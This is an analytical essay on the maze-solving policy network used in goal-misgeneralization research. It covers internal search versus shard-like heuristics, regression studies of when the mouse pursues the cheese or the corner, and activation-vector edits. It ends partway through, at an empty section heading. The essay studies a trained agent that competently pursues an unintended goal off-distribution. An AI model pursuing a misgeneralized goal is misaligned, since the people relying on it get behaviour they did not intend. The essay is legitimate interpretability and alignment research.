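# The cheese-seeking maze network: internal search or context-dependent heuristics?

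## The maze task, the network and the two questions about it

The maze network is a neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. It comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' (2022) experiments for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about trained systems that stay competent in unfamiliar surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse goes depends on the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) shows four examples. In two of them the mouse passes up the cheese and goes to the top-right corner, and in the other two the network steers it to the cheese with the same weights. In some other mazes the mouse reaches neither.

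Nobody programmed either destination into the network, yet the mouse finds its way to one or the other through mazes it has never been in, so it seems to be pursuing a goal. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a system that behaves like this must compare possible moves or routes and take the best, or whether a collection of learned rules is enough. The maze network is a convenient test case because anyone can see where the mouse is going and the network is tiny by current standards, with 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Mini and colleagues note that it is still large enough to be hard for people to understand.

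### The task

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. They range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. At each fork, only one branch leads the mouse to a given square.

The mouse starts at the bottom left. At each step the network receives a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze and picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put. The only reward is 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the run. A small maze sits in the middle of the picture with solid wall around it, so its top-right corner is in a different place from a large maze's, and the network cannot just head for a fixed pixel.

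Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a system acts, collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it so that the actions that led to reward grow more likely. The product is a policy, meaning a rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), plays a batch of runs with the current policy, compares how things turned out with how the network had predicted they would, shifts the probabilities accordingly and limits the size of each shift. It ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, or about 2,000 steps per maze. A mild discount made a reward 100 steps away worth about a tenth less than an immediate one, so quick routes paid slightly better. TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, adds that training went on until the mouse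 reached the cheese reliably, which rules out unfinished training as the reason for its later detours. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, who supervised the work of Mini and colleagues.)

There are in fact fifteen such networks, which differ in where the cheese could appear during training: only in the top-right square for one, anywhere in a 15×15 block for another. The maze network is the one with the 5×5 block, and this matters more than it might seem. If the cheese always sits in the corner square, going to the corner earns the full reward and the mouse has no need to respond to cheese at all. With a 5×5 block, that no longer works. A contributor to the discussion under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the 2023 blog post in which Turner's team presented its first results, asks what the mouse is supposed to do once it has arrived in the block. A policy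 that went to the corner and stopped would often miss the cheese. So the network must have learned to respond to cheese at least when the cheese is near the corner. (In a maze of 5×5 or less the block covers everything, so training did include some cheese close to the starting square.)

The same contributor concludes that the network learned several goals, and that some of them, such as going to the corner, would not earn the full reward alone. The point about reward isn't enough to establish that there are several goals, because "go to the top right, then to the cheese" is a single plan that would have earned the full reward. Evidence for separate goals has to come from what the mouse does elsewhere and from what researchers find inside the network.

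### The network

A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it detects the same pattern wherever it appears in the maze. The maze network stacks fifteen convolutions, each of which produces a set of parallel grids of numbers, called channels. These numbers are activations, which the network recomputes for every picture, while the weights stay fixed after training.

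The fifteen convolutions fall into three groups of five, called IMPALA blocks after an earlier reinforcement-learning system. Each block starts with one convolution and a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and so halves the side of the grid. Two residual blocks follow, each of which runs its input through two convolutions and adds the result to that input, so information can pass through with only a correction added. The three IMPALA blocks shrink the grid from 64×64 to 32×32, then to 16×16 and 8×8. The network then flattens all the values into one list and feeds it to a dense layer, in which every output can draw on every input. Before the dense layer, each convolution combines only nearby values, which limits how far along a corridor information can travel.

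The network ends in two output layers, called heads. The policy head gives the action probabilities. It has fifteen outputs for five actions because Langosco and colleagues used one design for all their games, and in the maze several outputs stand for the same move. The value head estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO uses this estimate as a baseline during training, but after training the mouse's moves depend only on the policy head.

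Most experiments on the network's interior focus on the output of the first residual block in the second IMPALA block, with eight convolutions before it and seven after. This layer has 128 channels of 16×16, or 32,768 activations. Since a 25×25 maze is mapped onto a 16×16 grid, each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide. Mini and colleagues overwrote or added to activations at this layer to change where the mouse went. A later project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, examined the last convolutional layer instead, where some channels indicate a direction to move in.

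The network has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current image alone. The original IMPALA design includes a recurrent part that carries information from one moment to the next, but Langosco and colleagues left it out and did not include earlier frames in the input. The mouse therefore cannot try a corridor, remember that it was a dead end and take the other one next time. The network must compute any route within a single pass, and start again from scratch at the next step. The lack of memory also makes the behaviour unusually easy to map, because a researcher can fully describe the policy in a given maze by placing the mouse on each open square in turn and recording the action probabilities.

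### Goal misgeneralization, search and shards

In Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if it keeps its skills off-distribution, that is, in situations that did not occur in training, but earns little reward there because it appears to optimize for something else. For the maze network, off-distribution means mazes with the cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. An agent that just blunders about is a different kind of failure. To draw the line precisely, Langosco and colleagues ask which of two stories better predicts the path τ that the agent took. In one story it acts to maximize some reward function R. In the other it is a mere "device" d, a fixed table that assigns actions to observations. Each story averages over its candidates, with a prior weight η for each:

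$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization is then low reward at test time together with $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a test on a 20×20 grid, the agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they reached one memorized route. The sums soon become intractable in large environments, so the judgment for the mazes is based on observing the mouse's behavior.

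The definition does not refer to the network's internals. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur in a network that runs no search, and that their work does not address whether their own networks run search. The test also scores one path at a time, so a mouse that goes to the corner in one maze and to the cheese in the next could count as goal-directed in both.

Internal search, by contrast, depends on how a system is structured. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or the like, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function", and contains an explicit representation of that function. In the maze network, this would be a computation that generates candidate actions or routes, scores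 them against an objective and picks the best. Good results alone do not show that the network contains such a computation. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without doing any search, since its designer did that. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned rival approaches such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals when doing so helps to predict it.

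The alternative to search is a network of finely tuned heuristics. A contextual heuristic is a learned rule that pushes towards an action when certain features are present, without comparing alternatives. An example is "Where an open corridor leads up and to the right, take it". Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect either outcome from training. They note that a general method for finding paths takes fewer words to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a training process that favours short descriptions might produce a system that searches. They also expect memory to make search easier to learn and pressure on running time to make it less likely. The maze network has no memory and computes its answer in a fixed number of steps, so these considerations do not establish in advance whether it searches.

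Quintin Pope and Alex Turner introduced different terms with their shard theory, which began as an account of human values. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary describes shards as influences on decision-making that are formed by rewarding events and activated by certain contexts. For example, when someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, this produces a lasting inclination towards friendship. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Shard Theory* also applies the idea to artificial networks, in which a computation that led to reward becomes more likely to fire again on similar input.

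For the mouse, this suggests one shard that draws it towards cheese and another that draws it towards the corner, each strongest in situations where it used to earn reward. In the comments under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, one of the post's authors says that the team looked for shards and, he thinks, found them. He adds that one should be able to predict which goal will be active from what earned reward in similar situations, for instance from whether the cheese is near the top-right corner. A mouse with shards could still use search, because the definition of a shard covers where an influence comes from and when it switches on, but not how the mouse then gets through the walls.

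The disputed claim is that a system can pursue a goal coherently off-distribution only if it carries out internal search. For the mouse, coherent pursuit would mean that in new mazes, its moves keep converging on one place from many different squares, by whatever route the walls allow. People who accept the claim doubt that any set of rules could cover so many new situations, while others think learned rules can generalize that well. Hubinger and colleagues did not go that far. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure that we can expect it to have a coherent objective, but conceded in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for this.

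### Which place, and which way

People who argue about the maze network tend to conflate two questions. Target selection is how the network selects a place to head for, and route-finding is how it finds the next step through the walls to that place. The puzzle of the cheese and the corner is about target selection, while the dispute over search, at least as most people picture it, is largely about route-finding.

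TurnTrout's questionnaire, in which readers could predict his team's findings before publication, shows how easily the two questions merge. Readers had to divide their confidence among three possibilities: the network has a "single mesa objective" that it plans over, it has several contextually activated goals, or it has something weirder. Only the single-objective option mentions planning. A network that chooses between the cheese and the corner based on context would count under "several goals" whether or not it then searches for a path. A network with one goal and a set of heuristics for reaching it would have to go under "weirder".

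Some readers kept the questions apart anyway. One expected the mouse to go right in general and turn to the cheese when near it, then guessed separately at how it solves mazes. It might follow the right-hand rule (walk with one hand on the wall), avoid shallow dead ends, or divide the maze into patches, work out which openings of each patch connect, and merge the patches into bigger ones. Another reader imagined a signal that spreads through the corridors from both the cheese and the mouse, alongside a separate habit of heading for the corner first. The right-hand rule would be hard to apply here, because following a wall requires knowing which way the mouse came, and a single picture hardly shows that. The other guesses about method are compatible with any guess about destination.

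| Target selection | Route-finding | Expected behaviour | Expected inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed target | Internal search | The mouse heads for the same kind of place in every maze; tempting dead ends do not divert it | One target signal; scores for squares or branches, which change when a distant wall changes |
| One fixed target | Contextual heuristics | The same destination, but the mouse gets stuck where a promising corridor ends blind | A target or just a direction; detectors for forks and dead ends; no comparison of branches |
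| Chosen by context | Internal search | Cheese in some mazes and corner in others, with a sound route to either | Several target signals of varying strength that feed one shared route computation |
| Chosen by context | Contextual heuristics | The destination varies, and the mouse may dither or stop short where rules conflict | Several rules that each push towards an action and add up at the output; no shared route computation |

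The network became well known for the finding that its destination changes with the maze. This finding supports the lower half of the table, but it alone doesn't settle whether the network searches, because that half includes both a network that searches and one that doesn't. A mouse that always went to the corner would not have been better evidence of search.

The table is simplified. A network might choose between cheese and corner by scoring each and taking the higher, which would be a search over destinations even if simple rules then guided every step. So "chosen by context" describes what an observer sees, and the mechanism behind the choice needs separate investigation. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later paper by other researchers, set out to study that mechanism directly in Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys and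 opens the matching locks on its way to a gem.

Finding a signal for the cheese's position doesn't distinguish between the rows either, since any network that sometimes goes to the cheese needs one. When Turner's team described such a signal as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, a reader of the blog post asked why it wasn't a belief about where the cheese is. One author replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation makes the mouse go to a place that depends on the cheese's position, and that the signal belongs to that part. On this view, the evidence to look for is how the rest of the network uses the signal.

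Route-finding has unclear cases too. Suppose a signal spreads from the cheese through the open corridors, and the mouse steps onto whichever neighbouring square has the strongest signal. This meets the definition of internal search because the network scores candidates and chooses the best, even though nothing in it represents a whole route. Merging patches is harder to classify, since it establishes what connects to what without scoring anything until the last step. The reader who suggested it also proposed testing the network in a maze with two long branches that both end at the top right. The experimenter would put the cheese at the end of one branch, then move it to the other and see whether the mouse changes course at the fork. A general pull towards the corner would not favour either branch, so to choose correctly every time, the network would have to connect the fork with the far end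 of a long corridor in one pass.

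## Where the mouse goes when the cheese is moved, and what predicts it

Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 5,239 randomly generated mazes, with the cheese outside its training block and off the route to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it went to the corner or to some third place. Any account of the network has to explain why the mouse usually goes to the cheese and in which mazes it doesn't.

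### Cheese, corner or neither

A single run is a noisy guide to the policy, because the mouse's moves are random draws from the action probabilities. Ulisse Mini, the paper's first author, proposed a picture that removes the noise, called a vector field. On each open square $s$, the researchers draw an arrow with the components

$$x(s)=\pi(\text{right}\mid s)-\pi(\text{left}\mid s),\qquad y(s)=\pi(\text{up}\mid s)-\pi(\text{down}\mid s)$$

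where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ on that square. If the network gives 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to staying put, the components are 0.6 and −0.04, and the arrow points almost straight to the right. Anyone can then follow the arrows from the start and see where a typical run leads. The arrows do lose some information. A square where the mouse is certain to stay put has no arrow, and neither does a square where it is equally likely to go left or right.

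In their first blog post, Mini and colleagues showed vector fields for about a dozen mazes. They chose mazes that looked interesting and were no larger than 18×18, and they warned that the selection was biased, since the mouse goes to the cheese in many others. In seed 95,942 (the seed is the number the game uses to generate a maze), the arrows lead to cheese in the bottom-right corner. In seed 89,327, the arrows lead to the cheese only from nearby squares, and everywhere else they lead to the top of the maze. In seed 59,195, the area from which the mouse goes to the cheese is even smaller, and from just three squares north of the cheese it heads for the top-right corner.

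The mouse behaves more strangely in the seed 0 maze. When it isn't near the cheese, it heads toward the top right, then settles on the right-hand side, far below the 5×5 block where the cheese was during training. The team found several mazes like this and at first dismissed them as exceptions, because they expected the network to have only a cheese goal and a corner goal. They later called that a mistake and concluded that the network's goals are richer than "get cheese" and "go to the top right".

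In seed 0, the mouse may be heading for some feature that is usually in the top-right corner but is elsewhere in this maze, or it may be heading for the corner and failing to find the way. A vector field looks the same in both cases, so these mazes are evidence against a simple two-goal explanation but give little support to any particular alternative.

### Decision squares

To find out what separates the cheese mazes from the others, the team needed mazes in which the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner. Often there is no choice, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. In the remaining mazes, the routes to the cheese and the corner start out together and then split. Because the mazes have no loops, they split at only one square, called the decision square.

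Peli Grietzer, who ran the statistics, drew 10,000 seeds at random from the first million and recorded one run in each maze. He discarded the mazes without a decision square. He also discarded those with cheese in the top-right 5×5 block, because they don't test off-distribution behaviour. That left the 5,239 mazes.

For each maze he computed eleven features that might matter. Ten are distances. They cover five pairs of landmarks (cheese and decision square, for example, or cheese and top-right square), and he measured each pair both by path distance and by straight-line distance. The eleventh is how far the cheese lies from the bottom-left of the full 25×25 grid. He then fitted logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability:

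$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots)}}$$

A negative coefficient $b$ means the mouse reaches the cheese less often as its feature grows. The fit included a penalty on large coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of useless features towards zero. In each round, Grietzer fitted the model on 80% of the mazes and checked its predictions on the other 20%. Guessing "cheese" every time would score 71.4%, which is the benchmark.

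Six of the eleven features beat the benchmark on their own. The other five, which include every distance between the decision square and the corner, scored between 70.8% and 71.3%, no better than the benchmark. The table lists the first six, with their coefficients in a regression on all six and in the three-variable regression that the paper treats as its main result.

| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient, six variables | Coefficient, three variables |
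|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight-line | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight-line | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Cheese to top-right square, path | 73.2% | +1.142 | not used |
| Cheese to 5×5 block, straight-line | 77.5% | +0.282 | not used |
| Cheese to 5×5 block, path | 73.5% | −0.003 | not used |
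| Accuracy of the whole regression | | 84.1% | 82.4% |

Using three distances reduces the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. No predictor could be right every time, because the mouse's moves are partly random, so the same maze can end differently on two runs.

Grietzer must have rescaled the distances before fitting the regression, presumably so that one unit is a typical deviation from the average. If the coefficients applied to distances in squares, cheese ten squares from the corner would take 14 off a sum that starts at 1.355 (the constant $b_0$), and the mouse would almost never reach it. If one unit is a typical deviation, the mouse has an 80% chance of reaching the cheese when all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one unit further from the corner cuts this chance to 49%. An extra unit of path distance from the decision square instead cuts it from 80% to 69%,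 and an extra unit of straight-line distance cuts it from 80% to 70%. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients, which change from one regression to the next. They base their argument on the signs and how stable those are.

They also dropped one variable at a time. Without the cheese's distance from the corner, accuracy falls from 82.4% to 75.9%, which is lower than the accuracy from using that distance alone. Without the path distance to the cheese it is 81.9%, and without the straight-line distance 81.7%. So most of the predictive power comes from the cheese's distance from the corner, and the other two distances can largely replace each other.

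In the discussion under their blog post, Mini and colleagues also posted plots of how often the mouse reached the cheese against the cheese's offset from the corner. The mouse was near-perfect inside the 5×5 block and did worse further out, though the decline wasn't linear. As they partly point out, only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner. None of the eleven features is the size of the maze, so some of the apparent effect of the corner could be due to large mazes being harder.

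One reader found the corner effect surprising for a different reason. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so the reader expected cheese to count equally in every part of the picture. One author replied that, by the same logic, the mouse's tendency to go to the top right would also be surprising. The architecture allows position-dependent behavior because the dense layer after the convolutions can weight each position separately.

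### The fourth variable

In the first blog post, Mini and colleagues reported different numbers from those in the paper. Their regression, fitted to 8,000 mazes and checked on 2,000 more, had an accuracy of 83.3%, against 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". The post used a different sample of mazes, which changed the benchmark, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the paper's. The paper kept three of the regression's four variables, which had coefficients of −2.786 for the cheese's distance from the corner, −1.084 for the path distance to the cheese and −0.623 for the straight-line distance. The fourth, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 block, had a coefficient of +1.326.

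The positive sign puzzled the team. They had expected the mouse to go for the cheese more readily when the choice came up near the corner, as it did in training, and a regression on this variable alone did give a negative sign. A reader warned them about multicollinearity. When variables are correlated, their separate effects are hard to estimate by regression, and even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading.

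Grietzer tried to address this in a follow-up analysis, which the team published in April 2023. He looked for variables that predict the outcome on their own and keep the same sign when combined with others, and the fourth variable did neither. Alone, it predicted the outcome with 70.8% accuracy, slightly worse than always guessing the same outcome. It improved predictions only alongside other variables, and its sign always flipped when it did. Adding back both this variable and the path distance from the cheese to the corner raised accuracy to 84.5%, but Grietzer saw no intuitive mechanism behind the extra variables and set them aside as artefacts.

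That may have been too quick. Another reader of the first post thought the positive sign was natural, because the longer the walk to the corner, the less likely the mouse is to go there and the more likely it is to go for the cheese. An agent that discounted distant rewards would behave this way, and discounting is the main rival explanation to the team's own.

### What a discounting agent would do

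Suppose that an agent attaches a fixed value $V_c$ to the cheese and a fixed value $V_k$ to the corner, and that each step of delay multiplies a value by $\gamma$, a number just below 1. Let $d_c$ and $d_k$ be the path distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner. The agent goes to the cheese if

$$V_c\,\gamma^{d_c}>V_k\,\gamma^{d_k},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad d_c-d_k<\frac{\ln(V_c/V_k)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

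The right-hand side is the same in every maze, so the agent has a single cutoff. If the discount is 0.1% per step, in line with the one used in training, and the cheese is worth 10 and the corner 10.1, the cutoff is about −10. The agent then goes to the cheese only if the cheese is at least ten steps nearer than the corner. With the cheese 5 steps away and the corner 20, the discounted values are 9.95 and 9.90, so the agent goes to the cheese. If a new wall lengthens the path to the cheese to 15 steps, the cheese's discounted value falls to 9.85 and the agent goes to the corner.

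This calculation doesn't use straight-line distance. A cheese five steps along a straight corridor is also five squares away in a straight line. If the corridor instead goes two squares up, two across and one down, the cheese is still five steps away but only 2.2 squares away in a straight line. The discounting agent treats the two mazes alike, so if the maze network goes to the cheese more often in the second one, fixed values and a discount can't be the whole explanation. Mini and colleagues emphasized this in their first post because they had found such an effect. Before the project began, shard theory had led Turner to propose looking for it.

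Some of the regression results do look like discounting, though. Since the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always runs through the decision square, and its length is $d_c+d_k$. In a regression that already includes $d_c$, a longer path between cheese and corner can only mean a longer walk from the decision square to the corner. A discounting agent would then go to the cheese more often, and the coefficient should be positive. In the six-variable regression it is +1.142. Grietzer read this as a sign flip and discarded the variable, but discounting supplies the mechanism that he found lacking. (The six variables overlap so much that the number itself isn't worth much.)

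Discounting less easily explains the strongest result in the data, which is that the mouse is drawn to cheese near the corner. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the mouse leaves its route to the top right and goes four squares out of its way to get the cheese. In the other, the cheese is two squares from the start, but the mouse walks past the turning. The cheese it passes up is closer both in steps (two against four) and in a straight line (2 squares against 2.8).

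No fixed values can produce both results if the corner is farther from the fork in the second maze, where the fork is near the start. For example, if the corner is 10 steps from the fork in the first maze and 30 in the second, then $d_c-d_k$ is −6 in the first and −28 in the second. An agent that takes the cheese at −6 has a cutoff above −6, so it must also take the cheese at −28. The same holds if the agent expects to pick up the cheese and then walk on to the corner. The detour is shorter in the second maze and delays a reward that was further off anyway, so the agent loses less by taking it.

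The small catchment in seed 59,195 supports the same conclusion. A discounting agent would also have a catchment around the cheese, with its boundary on the corridor between cheese and corner where their discounted values are equal. With the cutoff of −10, a cheese 16 steps from the corner attracts the agent from less than 3 steps away, and one 60 steps from the corner attracts it from up to 25 steps away. So the agent's catchment should grow as the cheese moves away from the corner, whereas the mouse becomes less attracted to the cheese.

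Two mazes picked to make a point are weak evidence by themselves, but the regressions on more than 5,000 mazes are consistent with them. The cheese's straight-line distance from the corner is the only variable whose removal substantially worsens the predictions. This is a better argument against fixed values and a discount than the one the team led with.

### How solid is the straight-line effect?

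The team's original argument depends on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese having its own effect after accounting for the path distance. This is hard to establish because the two distances have a correlation of 0.886. The variance inflation factor, a standard measure of this problem, compares the variance of a coefficient with what it would be if the variable were unrelated to the others. Statisticians often treat anything above 4 as a warning. In the three-variable regression, the cheese's distance from the corner has a harmless factor of 1.05. The path and straight-line distances to the cheese have factors of 4.64 and 4.66, so their coefficients are a little over twice as uncertain as they would otherwise be. In the six-variable regression, the factors for the two straight-line distances between the cheese and the corner reach about 108, because the corner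 square and the 5×5 block around it are nearly the same place.

Grietzer responded by running regressions on 200 random subsets of the variables to check whether the coefficients kept their signs. The coefficients of both distances to the cheese were negative every time. Mini and colleagues write that the coefficient of the cheese's distance from the corner never changed sign either, but the team's earlier reply to the reader who had raised the problem mentions a few flips for that variable, probably in subsets where its near-duplicate accounted for its effect instead.

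The paper is missing a minus sign in its six-variable regression, where it prints the coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese as +0.523. The April analysis gives −0.523 for the same regression, and its other five coefficients, constant and accuracy match the paper's to the last digit. The coefficient is −0.516 in the three-variable regression, so the misprint makes the sign appear to flip between the two. Such a flip would contradict the claim of a stable sign, and the method is meant to rule it out.

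The effect of straight-line distance has a stable sign, but dropping that variable lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 mazes out of 5,239. The team pointed out that dropping path distance lowers accuracy even less, by 0.5 points, although they are sure that path distance matters. Their reply is fair, because when two variables carry nearly the same information, removing either one barely lowers accuracy. A small loss therefore doesn't show whether a variable matters, and the team's confidence about path distance comes from another kind of evidence.

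The researchers edited mazes by hand. In one pair, they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. Edits of this kind reliably had this effect. The regressions record only whether a run reached the cheese. A longer path gives the mouse more randomly sampled steps on which it could turn the wrong way, so it could arrive less often even if its initial preference were unchanged. The edited mazes avoid this problem because the researchers looked directly at the probability of the first step towards the cheese. The reverse edit, which changes the straight-line distance but not the path distance, is harder to make. The few they managed gave mixed results, which they described as suggestive but hard to interpret.

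When Grietzer repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy at all. The other results were much the same. The April write-up calls the lack of a drop in accuracy the biggest source of doubt about the effect, describes the evidence for the effect as weak, and says Turner would no longer make it a headline result. The effect is also missing in some of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with other cheese regions.

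The paper came out six months later and makes stronger claims in its main text. Mini and colleagues write that the network's pursuit of goals is "*perceptually activated* by visual proximity to cheese". They also report that their conclusions held on the second dataset, without mentioning the exception. Only the appendix keeps the more cautious tone, which the evidence supports better. None of these checks addresses a further problem, which is that the regression assumes each extra unit of path distance has the same effect on the weighted sum. If the effect per unit actually shrinks or grows with distance, a closely related variable such as straight-line distance can pick up the difference and appear to have its own influence.

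### Competing heuristics or an odd utility function

Grietzer and Turner attribute this behavior to training, where the cheese was always in the top-right block and the routes to the cheese and to the corner almost never diverged outside that block. So when a move earned reward by heading towards the cheese rather than just the corner, the cheese was nearly always close to both the mouse and the corner. On their account, the network generalized both conditions softly, so each kind of closeness gradually increases the cheese's influence on the mouse, with no sharp threshold. The network also seems to respond to more than one version of "close". They stressed that they had not checked the training mazes for counterexamples.

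In shard theory's terms, these conditions set how active the cheese shard is, and the network's decision comes from a vote among heuristics whose weights depend on the context. This account predicts the detour pair, because only the cheese near the corner resembles training. It also predicts an effect of straight-line distance, but less precisely, because the theory doesn't specify in advance which measures of closeness the network will learn.

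One of their two reasons for preferring this description to a utility function, meaning a fixed score for each outcome, is a suspicion, which they called weak, that the mouse is dynamically inconsistent, so that its priorities within a single maze change as it moves. The discounting agent is consistent because each step along the corridor before the decision square brings the cheese and the corner one step closer, so both values grow by the same factor and its preference stays the same. A mouse that responds to straight-line distance might behave differently. If a winding corridor passes close to the cheese, separated from it by a wall, and then leads away, the pull of the cheese could rise and then fall while the number of steps to it falls steadily.

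The regressions can't test this suspicion, which remains unconfirmed, because they look at only one square per maze. Vector fields can, because they cover every square, but they need careful reading. The mouse goes to the cheese from nearby and to the corner from further away, but this isn't a sign of inconsistency, because the discounting agent does the same. A sign of inconsistency would be the mouse favouring one target early in a corridor shared by the cheese and corner routes, and the other target later in it.

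Their other reason was that a list of heuristics and the conditions that trigger them might describe the mouse's behaviour more compactly than a utility function. Even if some utility function fits the mouse's choices, it would have to make the value of the cheese depend on an odd mixture of distances.

They conceded that a simple utility function might still explain the behavior, and they sketched one. In their sketch, the agent receives some value on every turn, more the closer it is to the top right, and a constant bonus for standing on the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the run. Going to cheese that is many steps away then keeps the agent from settling near the corner for many turns. The agent gives up less value to reach cheese close to the corner, because it already receives high value on the turns spent getting there. This reproduces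 both of the effects that the team was confident about, those of the cheese's distance from the corner and the path distance to the cheese. It doesn't explain the more doubtful effect of the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese.

They doubted that a model of this kind would hold up once someone worked out its predictions for each maze, but they said it deserved a fair test. Seed 0 would be a good place to start, because an agent with this utility function should not settle far below the corner if an open route leads closer to it.

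Even a perfect fit would describe only the mouse's behavior. The three-variable regression itself scores the cheese from three distances and predicts the mouse's choice from that score, but nobody treats it as a description of how the network works internally.

### Choosing a branch and finding the way

In the regressions, three distances in the maze predict fairly well where the mouse ends up, so the network isn't choosing between cheese and corner at random. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals depending on context. The data fit that conclusion, but they also fit a single goal with an unusual definition, such as the utility function above. They don't fit a fixed preference for the cheese or for the corner, or the simplest trade-off between the two.

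These results contain much less information about route-finding. In about 3,700 of the 5,239 mazes, the mouse left the route to the corner and reached cheese in a part of the maze where cheese had rarely or never been in training. The network must therefore be able to identify the branch that leads to the cheese at least much of the time, but it could do that with or without internal search.

The edits that lengthened the path come closest to testing whether the network computes a route. If the mouse turns away from the cheese because a wall has made the path longer, the network is responding to the walls between them as well as to the cheese's location. A route computation would do this, but so could a cruder rule, such as one that weakens the mouse's attraction to the cheese when there is a lot of wall between them. The team made these edits to learn what influences the mouse's choice,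 not how the network measures the length of a path.

A study of route-finding would count the wrong turns at the forks after the decision square, where the mouse has already committed to one target and only one branch leads there. The regressions measure only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so a mouse that set off towards the cheese and got stuck in a dead end counts the same as one that walked straight to the corner.

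## Adding and subtracting activation differences

The cheese and the top-right corner both affect where the mouse goes, but its behaviour alone can't show whether the two influences are separate inside the network. Mini and colleagues tried to remove one and keep the other. For their first edit, they measured how the activations halfway through the network change when cheese appears in a maze, then subtracted that change at every step the mouse took. In most mazes, the mouse stopped going to the cheese and headed for the top right instead.

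### How the cheese vector works

The researchers start with two pictures of the same maze, both with the mouse on its starting square. One picture includes the cheese and the other doesn't. They run the network on each picture as far as the layer with 128 channels of 16×16, and subtract the activations without cheese from the activations with cheese. The resulting 32,768 numbers are the cheese vector. If $A(m,c,s)$ stands for the layer's activations in maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse on square $s$, $s_0$ is the starting square and $\varnothing$ means no cheese, then the cheese vector is

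$$v=A(m,c,s_0)-A(m,\varnothing,s_0)$$

At every step the mouse takes, the researchers let the network compute as far as the same layer, add a multiple $\alpha$ of the cheese vector, and let the remaining layers turn the altered activations into action probabilities:

$$A'(m,c,s)=A(m,c,s)+\alpha v$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the vector. The researchers compute $v$ once per maze, so the correction is the same wherever the mouse stands. They tried other values of $\alpha$ but found no appreciable gain.

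Suppose the layer had only two activations, and on the starting square they were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1), so subtracting it from (1, 3) necessarily gives the activations without cheese. Now suppose the mouse has moved, and the activations with cheese are (4, 1). Without cheese they might be (2, 1), because the network's response to cheese can depend on what else is nearby. Subtracting the cheese vector gives (3, 0) instead, and the later layers may not be able to process those activations sensibly.

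The team gave this as the reason the edit is more than an indirect way of removing the cheese. The reason holds when the mouse is near the cheese but not when it is far away, because convolutions only combine nearby values. Mini and colleagues calculated that cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only a 10×10 block of the 256 activations in each channel at this layer. Each activation depends on a patch of the maze roughly 16 squares across. If that patch contains the cheese but neither the mouse nor its starting square, the mouse's position doesn't affect the activation, so the subtraction restores exactly the value it would have had without cheese.

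When the mouse and its starting square are both more than about 16 squares from the cheese, horizontally or vertically, subtracting the activation difference gives the later layers the same activations as removing the cheese from the image. Few positions meet that condition, and none do in a maze smaller than 16×16. For all other positions, the subtraction is an approximation, and only experiments can show how close it is.

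### Effect, controls and limits

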